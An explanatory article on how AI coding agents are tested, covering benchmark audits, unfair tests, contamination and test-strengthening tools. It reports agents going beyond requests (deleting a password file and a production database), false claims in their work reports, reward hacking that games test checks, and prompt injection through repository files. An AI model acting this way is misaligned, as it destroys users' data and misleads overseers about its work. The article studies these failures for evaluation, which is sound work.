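# Red-teaming and automated testing of AI coding agents: what the methods catch and miss

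## What is tested when an AI agent writes code

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a software task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A developer describes in ordinary language what the software should do, and minutes or hours later the agent returns a changed program and a short message about the changes. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) observe in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that users check whether the feature works but rarely read the code. Developers therefore rely on tests for much of the checking they once did by reading the code. These tests cover both the code the agent delivers and the agent's conduct while producing it.

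### How the agent works

A language model on its own can only return text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, permissions and instructions that let it act. Strictly speaking, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and one harness can run different models.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how the Codex coding agent works. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, its own standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working directory, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, e.g. to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can repeat hundreds of times for one user request. The loop ends when the model stops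 requesting tools and writes a closing message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

A coding agent does not follow a fixed order of steps. In a typical run described in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs them, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits those files, and runs the tests again. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent normally stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information, and the user then checks the result by hand. The user can also set a condition, such as a number of passing tests, and a second model then sends the agent back to work until it meets the condition or reaches its limit on attempts.

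Claude Code can run any command that its user could type at the terminal. In manual mode, it asks before it edits a file or runs a command. Recent versions start in a different mode, in which an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Claude Code saves copies of files so that the user can undo edits, but it can't undo changes to a remote database or a live website.

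A finished run produces a patch (the set of code changes, called a pull request when the agent submits it to a project for merging), a transcript of every action, and the agent's closing report. Testers use the patch to judge the code, and the transcript, the report, and the state in which the agent left the machine to judge its conduct.

### Code and conduct can fail separately

Wu and colleagues describe a run in which an agent worked carefully but produced dangerous code. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had to rebuild the part of a Java program that imports and exports archives. It read eleven related files, wrote the code, compiled the whole project and wrote 27 checks of its own. It then found and fixed a fault with corrupt archives and extended the checks to 33. A supervisor watching these steps would have had little to object to, and the code passed all 14 functional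 tests that the researchers had kept hidden. It failed all four hidden security tests because an uploaded file could determine what kind of object the program created.

Conversely, an agent can do a task well and still cause damage along the way. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent products a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, and another was the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords along with the rubbish. A test that checked only whether the folder was tidy would have passed. The paper also cites a 2026 incident in which an agent erased a company's production database and its backup during a migration.

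*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model, an AI model that grades a transcript or a patch, to score both whether the agent met the objective and how it acted along the way in the same runs. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, missed the objective in 1% of the tasks that asked for new code. In nearly 10%, it made changes to its environment that the task did not need, such as installing packages.

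Records of ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found that agents broke instructions and wrote faulty code in the same session only 0.71 times as often as would be expected if the two were unrelated. Some of this difference may come from combining two settings, since agents broke instructions more often in terminal sessions and wrote faulty code more often in code editor sessions. Still, the figure gives no reason to trust an agent that writes good code to follow its instructions.

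### One flawed importer and six ways of checking it

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a document importer that unpacks users' zip archives into a folder. The name of each file in an archive can include a path, and the agent writes code that joins this name to the folder's path and saves the file there. This works for ordinary archives, but a name can also contain steps up and out of the folder. An attacker can therefore craft an archive that writes files elsewhere, for instance over the program's settings. Security specialists call this flaw path traversal. The example is adapted from Wu and colleagues, whose benchmark measures how often agents write code that is both working and secure.

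A **functional test** runs the program on chosen inputs and checks that it does what the developer asked. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the usual two sets: tests that fail before the change and should pass after it, and tests that pass before the change and should still pass after it, which check that the change broke nothing else. A hidden test is one the agent cannot see while it works. The flawed importer passes all of these tests, hidden or not, unless one of them includes a hostile archive, and adding more ordinary archives would not change that.

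**Static analysis** searches code for known faulty patterns without running it. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends such scanners for finding common bugs and violations of coding standards. A scanner could flag the importer if it has a rule about archive names that reach a file-writing command and can trace the name through the code in between. The same rule might also flag a safe importer whose protective check the tool does not recognise.

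An **exploit test** attacks the running program and checks whether the attack works. Here the tester uploads a crafted archive and looks for a new file outside the folder, which shows whether the importer is vulnerable to that attack. Testers also need functional tests, because an importer that does nothing would pass the exploit test.

In a **review**, a person or a judge model reads the patch and decides whether it is acceptable. A reviewer who looks only for whether the feature is there will probably overlook the missing check, but could spot it by considering who might upload an archive.

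In **red-teaming**, people or another model deliberately try to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Testers of coding agents make harmful requests or use prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads, such as a repository file, to make it follow someone other than its user. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful outcome. These tests would not reveal the flaw in the importer, because nobody attacked the agent while it was writing the program. A red team could find the flaw by attacking the finished program, but that would be an exploit test.

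A **behaviour audit** puts the agent in a staged situation. One model plays the user and the environment, and a judge model grades what the agent does. The transcript of the importer task would show that the agent read the right files, kept to its own folder and ran the tests, so the audit would correctly grade its conduct as acceptable.

### False passes and false rejections

Any check can err in two directions.

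| | The check accepts | The check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound code or conduct** | Correct pass | False rejection |
| **Faulty code or conduct** | False pass | Correct rejection |

The importer that passes its functional tests is a false pass. OpenAI gives an example of a false rejection, a task from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The only problem described was that the library ignored one of a function's settings, but the test required the repaired code to issue a warning in an exact wording. The project's developers had settled that wording in a discussion the agent could not see, so a correct repair would almost certainly have failed.

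Checks on conduct err in the same ways. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) points out that if a tester scores only completion, an agent has "done the task" even when it force-deletes a protected branch (a line of development that the project has shielded from deletion). Checks can also be too strict. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a detector for false statements in agents' reports. It flagged a statement that an installation command had created a certain file. The file had been absent before, and the command had succeeded and normally creates that file, but the agent had not checked afterwards. Requiring more evidence catches more false reports but also rejects some true ones.

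To identify false positives and false negatives, a tester needs a standard of correctness, which software engineers call a test oracle. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that a wrong oracle can reject valid behaviour or overlook a defect. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) write a test as a pair (x, o), where x is an input or a series of actions and o is the judgment of whether the outcome is right. Without o, the test shows only that the program ran. Agents often write tests with weak checks of the result or none. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) reports that the share of new test files with a strong check of the expected result ranged from 18% to 67%, depending on the agent.

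For code, the standard can come from the existing program, but the test then treats present behaviour as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which tests that a model generated from faulty code inherited the faults, and fault detection fell from 25% to about 14%. The standard can also come from the agent's own reading of the request. Sion and April distinguish the specification from the agent's interpretation of it. The agent derives both the program and the tests from its interpretation, so if that differs from the specification, the program and tests agree with each other and are both wrong. Even an agent that reads the request correctly tests only what it thought of. In Sion and April's own experiment, the agents' programs were correct, but a separate verifier that started without the agent's conversation detected more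 of 46 deliberately planted faults than the agent's own tests did. However, the verifier sometimes applied a wrong standard of its own.

An agent's conduct is judged against what the user authorised, which users seldom write down. Qu and colleagues define an out-of-scope action as one that the request does not authorise, either explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads a location listed in advance as sensitive. This definition is exact, but someone still has to decide which actions the request authorises. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) stresses that the same request can produce different but equally acceptable results from one run to the next, so there is rarely one right course of action to compare against.

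A tester can show that a statement in an agent's report is false by comparing it with the transcript, but to call it dishonest the tester must also know what the model had concluded when it wrote the statement. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) warns that a poor standard for judging dishonesty will either mistake an honest error for dishonesty or miss a dishonest report. Below, "false reporting" has the weaker sense that Yang and colleagues adopt, a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions and results, whatever the reason for it.

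### Eight classes of failure

The importer could have gone wrong in many other ways.

| Failure class | What it could look like in the importer |
|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour | Documents in subfolders disappear during the import. |
| Breakage elsewhere | The agent edits a shared function for file names, and the export feature stops working. |
| Poor maintainability | The patch duplicates unpacking code that the project already has, so later repairs need doing twice. |
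| Security flaw | A crafted archive writes outside the folder. |
| Reward hacking | The code recognises the test archives and returns the expected answer without unpacking anything. |
| Obedience to hostile text | A repository file tells agents to send passwords to an outside address, and the agent complies. |
| Overreach | The agent deletes an old uploads folder that it took for clutter. |
| False reporting | The closing message mentions a test on damaged archives that the agent never ran. |

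An AI coding agent can be tested for faults in its code (wrong behaviour, breakage, poor maintainability and security flaws) and faults in its conduct (obedience to hostile text, overreach and false reporting). Reward hacking, which means passing the scored check without doing the task it stands for, is both, because the agent chooses to use a trick that is usually in the patch itself. In overreach, the user makes a harmless request that could be fulfilled safely, but the agent goes further than the user allowed. Qu and colleagues distinguish overreach from similar faults because it needs neither an attacker nor a score to exploit.

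Yang and colleagues checked 435 agent reports from real sessions against the record of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. Many of these claims appeared alongside work the agent had really done. In one case, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged.

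Tang and colleagues counted failures more broadly, using 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. Agents had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes, misreported their work in 23%, written faulty code in 18% and gone beyond the request in 10%, with some episodes counted in more than one category. The table has no separate class for broken instructions because some, such as unauthorised deletions, are overreach and others, such as ignored design requirements, are wrong behaviour. Over the study period, the overall rate of problems per user message fell, but the shares of broken instructions and misreporting rose.

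These figures cover only what developers noticed and complained about in the conversation. The study's seven headings do not include security flaws, and a developer whose importer unpacks every archive correctly has no reason to complain.

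## Running a project's own tests on an agent's change

Established software projects usually have developer-written tests, and running them on an agent's patch is the natural first check. The result does not depend on a user noticing a fault or on a reviewer's opinion. The best-known benchmarks for coding agents use the same check, and detailed audits of those benchmarks by several teams give the clearest measurements of how often a project's own tests reject correct work.

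### Replaying a resolved issue

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks built from the public history of 12 Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have already resolved. In one, a user of SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)`.

1. The tester finds a pull request that the project merged, that resolved an issue and that changed at least one test file. The tester then separates the new tests from the fix itself, which is known as the reference patch.
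2. The tester restores the code as it stood just before the pull request and installs it, so that `kernS` crashes again.
3. The tester runs the tests in the changed files twice, first on the old code and then with the reference patch added. Tests that go from failing to passing check the fix, and those that pass both times serve as regression tests, which guard against new breakage.
4. The agent receives the text of the issue and the old code. The tests and the reference patch stay hidden.
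5. The tester adds the hidden tests and the agent's patch to a clean copy of the old code and runs both sets of tests. The patch passes only if every one of them passes.

Steps 1 to 3 eliminate most pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 93,000, of which 11,407 met the conditions in step 1 and 2,294 remained after the trial runs. The median task has one test of the fix and 51 regression tests.

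The tests are set up so that the old code fails and the developers' own fix passes. An agent therefore can't pass by doing nothing, and at least one correct answer exists. The procedure reliably catches a patch that leaves the reported case unsolved or breaks behaviour that the regression tests cover. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that the procedure counts a half-finished fix, a fix that breaks something else and a run that produces no usable patch as the same failure.

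The regression tests come only from the test files that the original pull request changed, so they can miss damage to parts of the project covered by other test files. Some wrong patches do pass, which shows that the tests are too weak, and researchers have extended the test suites to catch more of them. False rejections are harder to demonstrate because a patch that fails may simply be wrong.

### Correct patches that fail

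The new test for `kernS` is fair. According to OpenAI, it evaluates the expression from the bug report and checks the answer, so any working repair will pass. Many other tests favor one particular fix, because a developer who writes tests for a pull request wants to confirm that the fix in that request works and has no reason to allow for others.

OpenAI first tried to remove the unfair tasks in 2024. It hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI treated it as faulty if any one of them reported a serious problem. By that rule, 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% had descriptions that were too vague. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and assembled SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500, from the rest. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on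 the new one. Easier tasks explain only part of the increase, since agents' scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

By early 2026 the best models solved about 81% of Verified and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did not solve consistently over 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 had material faults in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict and enforced one particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, they tested features that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other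 faults.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a test can be too strict. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to include type hints, the notes that say what kind of value a Python variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, and their new test file begins by importing that function by name. An agent can make the diagrams come out exactly as the user wanted, but unless it also creates a function with that name in the right file, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run.

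Jimenez and colleagues had foreseen this problem and discarded tasks whose tests, when run on the old code, produced the errors typical of a missing name. The pylint task passed that filter and later the 2024 human screening. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes a later benchmark pipeline, also concludes that tests that cannot start until the fix is applied are unsuitable, because they understate what a model can do.

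The second example comes from SymPy again. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x that satisfy

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p),

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is itself a multiple of p, that remainder is 0 and x = 0 is a solution. The issue reports that the function misses this solution, and gives the case a = 17 × 17, n = 5, p = 17. A correct patch adds a check for it. However, the pull request that resolved the issue also resolved two others about the same function, and its notes announce support for composite moduli, i.e. values of p that are not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, while the agent sees the text of only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested repair correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

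### How common the fault is

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model kept failing, and it would be a mistake to read it as a rate for the benchmark. In numbers of tasks,

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82, and 82 / 500 = 16.4%.

So at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks are faulty. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests accept at least one solution, but they may still reject others that are correct.

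Other estimates differ widely. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks in Verified were flawed. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch in only one of 27 issues. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two judge models to rate the tests of every task and flagged 23% as too demanding.

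| Source | Cases examined | What counts as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | Material fault in tests or description | 59.4% (16.4% of all 500) |
| METR | 27 issues on which an agent's patch had failed | A maintainer would have merged the failed patch | 3.7% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 tasks | Both judge models can describe a reasonable fix that would fail | 23% |

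METR's and OpenAI's figures came from very different samples, so they aren't necessarily incompatible. OpenAI looked at the tasks where faulty tests are concentrated. Aggarwal and Hu found that this concentration is strong. Their judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions to the public leaderboard had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved. METR's 27 issues came from a pilot and a secondary check and were not randomly selected. They covered three projects, and the patches came from older agents, the earliest from mid-2024.

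The age of the agents matters because older, weaker agents have more genuine failures, so faulty tests account for a smaller share of the total. Suppose the tests for the 82 faulty tasks reject every patch. An agent that scores 40% fails 300 of the 500 tasks, and faulty tests account for 82 of those failures, or 27%. An agent that scores 80% fails 100 tasks, and faulty tests account for 82% of those failures.

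METR's count was also narrower, because it asked maintainers (the developers who decide what a project accepts) whether they would merge a particular patch that had failed, while OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch. If an agent submitted a bad patch to a task with unfair tests, OpenAI would count the task as faulty but METR would not. Maintainers also reject working code for its style, so METR could easily have counted a correct but untidy patch as rightly rejected. When METR showed maintainers the projects' own past fixes without saying where they came from, they approved only 68% of them.

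Finally, 27 cases is a small sample. Even if it were random, one case in 27 would give a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1% to 19%, which includes 16.4%. METR used its figure to justify assuming that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. That assumption was reasonable for the agents in its study but gets worse as agents improve.

Aggarwal and Hu come closest to estimating a rate for the whole benchmark. Their two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, are given only the description and the tests. They judge whether every correct fix that competent developers might write from the description alone would pass. One flagged task asks for a fix to a date field in Django, a framework for building websites, that crashes on very large years. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", but the issue does not say what to return. On tasks that people had already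 classified, the pair flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. These were clear cases, however, and the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the unstated requirements in the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they did the same to tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. They read some of this second group and found that most had fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one that the original tests rightly covered. So at most 61% of the regraded patches in the flagged group were correct. Counting that full 61% as correct would raise the leading submissions' scores by up to 12 percentage points.

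### Models that remember the answer

GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, even though faulty tests should lower every agent's score. In one of these tasks, from Django, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 had learned information from Django's later release notes. Its written reasoning mentioned that a setting with that name may have been introduced around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and the model added it.

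Researchers call this contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the benchmark's tasks or their solutions. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its tasks come from popular public projects, which developers of coding models train on. Contamination also changes the effect of an unfair test, because a model that remembers the name `edit_only` passes, while a model working from the issue alone is unlikely to guess the name and so fails. The passing model's code may be perfectly good, but the pass is no longer evidence that it could have solved the problem unaided, and comparing the two models' scores would partly measure which had seen more of the benchmark.

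Passing an unfair test does not by itself prove that an agent remembered the answer. The 30 leading submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks Aggarwal and Hu flagged, and an agent may guess the missing detail or infer it from conventions in the surrounding code. OpenAI therefore tested for memory directly by having GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the description, the reference patch and the tests so that it could recognise a correct recollection, and it had 15 turns to vary its approach. After each turn, a judge model rated how much specific information the tested model had produced beyond what it had been given. Another judge checked whether GPT-5 had given away the answer in the strongest cases, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

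All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 gave the exact condition that one fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, gave details of the description and the corrected line of code. These examples don't show how often this happens.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many of the tasks in Verified had leaked to models. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without access to the code, while human experts watched for correct details that the model could not have taken from the prompt. For each model they tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed some sign of leakage, and for more than 18% the model recalled content from the patch or the tests. The 18% figure is the safer estimate, because the milder signs included in the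 65% figure include naming the right file, which a model might do from general familiarity with the project.

Chen and colleagues then measured how much this familiarity raised the success rate. They reworded the issues, renamed the projects' files and functions, rearranged the code and rewrote some of it without changing its behavior. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes made no difference to the success rate on tasks created after the models were released, so they had not simply made the work harder.

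*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect for recent models. It tested whether a model had trained on a project, and whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. Leaving out the tasks that met both conditions cut most leading submissions' scores on medium-difficulty tasks by more than a fifth, but the loss shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. The two studies may be measuring different kinds of memory. *BenchChecker* removes tasks whose solution the model has probably seen, while the disguise also takes away the model's general knowledge of how Django or SymPy is laid out, and the renaming had the largest effect. That knowledge is useful for work on Django but not on a company's private code, so either kind of memory will tend to make a public benchmark overstate how well a model would do on private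 code.

One easy check for contamination is to see whether the agent's patch resembles the reference patch. The benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports low similarity on its own tasks as a reassuring sign, but acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination. Wu, He and colleagues explain why the check is inconclusive. A model may write the same few lines as the reference because the issue allows few other fixes, and a model that remembers the idea of a fix may write it differently.

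### The replacement benchmark and its repair

After its audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI. Its tasks are longer, and each adds a written list of requirements and interfaces to the issue, which ought to prevent failures like the one in the pylint example. OpenAI's probes had also found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could produce a complete reference patch. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

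OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automated filter first read the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews followed. In the first, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and investigated why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found four main kinds of fault.

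| Fault | What happens | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details of the fix that the prompt does not specify. | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check a requirement that the prompt omits and the agent could not reasonably infer. | False rejection |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points towards behaviour that the tests reject. | False rejection |
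| Low-coverage tests | The tests leave part of the requested feature unchecked. | False pass |

The agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Their judgments about the kind of fault overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often saw several faults in the same task. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. This difference matters most to someone relying on a pass, because low-coverage tests can pass incorrect changes, but the audit does not explain it. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that the filter selected, so any faults in the other 445 are missing from both totals.

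OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the reversal on SWE-Bench Verified is a reason to trust no leaderboard without an audit trail. That trail would include the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on a cleaner subset.

Repairing an unfair task means changing either the tests or the instructions. Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests, and in one case the loosened version would have accepted a plainly wrong file path. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) kept nearly all the hidden tests unchanged and added the missing details to the instructions. One task, from the security scanner vuls, asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents used the name of its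 folder, "Sample.app", as the instructions seemed to say, but the test expected "Sample". After the team added an instruction to drop ".app", all five systems it compared solved the task, which none had solved before. The team discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the developers had happened to write their fix, because explaining the requirement would have revealed the solution.

When its reviewers edited a task's text in response to a reported fault, the team tested directly whether the revised text was fair. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the revised text, and the team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

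In all, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Those 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, far above OpenAI's 30%, but the two figures count different things. In 247 of the 480, the main fault was in the grading program or the environment, and many of those repairs only narrowed the set of tests that a script would run. In another 141, the main fault was that the instructions left out requirements. But some of the grading faults did cause good work to fail. One task required the agent to change a data file that the hidden tests also modified, and the old grading program could not add its tests on top of the agent's edit. Two models lost 44 runs to conflicts like this.

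Claude Opus 5 solves 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4%) in the repaired benchmark. Scores rose partly because the tasks that were hardest to grade are gone and the instructions are now more detailed. Dan and colleagues also cut off the network during each run so that an agent can't download the original fix. A model could still recall a fix from its training, since all the fixes were public before the tested models came out.

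## Adding tests that the original suite lacked

A correct patch will pass the project's own tests unless the tests are unfair, but a wrong patch may pass them too. Suppose a shop's function `shipping(total)` should return 0 for orders of 50 euros or more and 5 for smaller ones. A test that tries only an order of 80 never runs the line that charges 5, so a wrong charge there would go undetected. A second test with an order of 20 runs that line, but if it checks only that the result is a number, a charge of 500 passes. Measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, would reveal the line that the first test misses but not the weak check in the second.

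### Comparing an agent's patch with the reference patch

The easiest remedy is to run the project's test files that SWE-bench leaves out. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) did this with 877 patches that had passed, from three agents that had solved between 53% and 62% of SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passes, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

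The team used differential testing, running two versions of a program on the same input and looking for different results, to find faults that no existing test would catch. Their tool, PatchDiff, traces how the project's tests reach the changed code. It then gives a model both patches and the surrounding code, and the model writes tests meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch to discard tests whose results vary by chance.

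One SymPy issue reported that creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point had none. An agent's patch stopped the crash by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, and it passed the original tests. PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the reference patch rejects and the agent's patch accepts.

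PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and running all the project's tests had missed 215 of these. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue did not specify how the code should behave where the difference appeared. They applied the sample's error rate to all 260, added 23 patches that only the project's own tests had caught, and estimated that 11% of passing patches are wrong. Counting those patches as correct would inflate the agents' scores by about 6 points.

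The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If they were all wrong, the same calculation would give

(73/77 × 260 + 23) / 877 ≈ 31%.

The patches that nobody could classify therefore matter more to the result than the ones the team did classify.

### UTBoost

PatchDiff writes tests for one patch at a time. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added tests to the benchmark itself, so that later agents would be tested on them too. They gave GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project. The model narrowed down where new tests belonged to a file, then a function, then particular lines, and then wrote the tests. The reference patch was again the standard. When an agent's patch and the reference patch got different results on a new test, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. Generating the tests cost about $1.60 per task.

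In one task from seaborn, a plotting library, the agent must make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both x and y. UTBoost added a case with missing values only in x, and an agent's patch that had passed the original test stopped with an error.

The team found insufficient tests in 36 tasks. SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from the original benchmark, contained 23 of them, and the 500-task Verified contained 26, with 13 in both. On the 23 Lite tasks, 170 of the 599 passing patches that agents had submitted (28%) were wrong. On the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of 584 (16%) were wrong. These percentages cover only tasks where UTBoost had exposed weak tests, so they are not error rates for the whole benchmarks. The paper's total of 345 wrong patches also includes some that passed because the grading program misread the test logs.

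In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran UTBoost's tests on all 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents that led Verified at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 105 patches, about 1%. The rejected patches came from only 10 tasks, compared with the 26 found in UTBoost, perhaps because newer agents no longer made some of the mistakes that UTBoost had caught.

### SWE-ABS and mutation testing

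SWE-ABS is a more targeted way of strengthening the same benchmark. In its first stage, GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, SWE-ABS finds the lines that affect the changed lines or depend on them, within the same function or class. If the tests don't run all of those lines, GPT-5 writes tests for the ones they miss.

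The second stage builds on mutation testing, which measures how good a set of tests is by planting faults in copies of the program. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and the share of mutants that the tests catch is the mutation score. In the shipping example, a mutant could replace "50 or more" with "more than 50". Tests with orders of 80 and 20 run every line, but the mutant passes them even if they check the exact charge. A test with an order of exactly 50 catches it. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) restricts each mutant to one changed line, on the traditional assumptions that competent programmers make mostly small mistakes and that tests that catch simple faults will catch many complex ones.

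SWE-ABS has a model write mutants that are harder to spot. These patches look right and pass the existing tests but get the issue slightly wrong. One task from astropy, an astronomy library, requires a file reader to accept the special value "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", which none of the existing tests tried. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and behaves differently from the reference patch. If a mutant meets both conditions and still passes the tests, the model writes a test to reject it. If a mutant is equivalent to the reference patch but fails a test, the model loosens that test. On a sample of 100 mutants, the automatic verdict on equivalence matched a human verdict 98% of the time.

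*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) uses models in a similar way on small programming problems and runs a much larger set of tests on the mutants that survive.

Yu, Cao and colleagues measured what each step added on the 500 tasks in Verified.

| Tests added | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| The model's first tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Plus tests aimed at uncovered code | 198 | 11.3 points |
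| Plus tests aimed at mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the effect came from the first step, in which a capable model wrote more tests while able to see the reference patch. Targeting uncovered lines added little, and the mutants added considerably more.

The full set of tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches, or 19.8%. The top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, so the harder benchmark did not have stronger tests. The cost was about $2.50 per task.

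The researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes. In one task, Django's "Save as new" button should have appeared for anyone with permission to add records. The agent's patch also required permission to change them, and the original tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them.

### Tests that copy the reference patch's quirks

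Some of the new tests were unfair. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which a generated test required an incidental detail of the reference patch, even after the automatic loosening. One of these tasks concerned pytest, a testing tool, which crashed when it displayed binary data. The reference patch happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, so a generated test required 42 characters or fewer. A patch that displayed the data safely at greater length would have failed.

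The team corrected or removed these tests by hand before calculating the results above. With the 53 tasks excluded instead, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. A team that skipped the manual inspection would not know which rejections to distrust.

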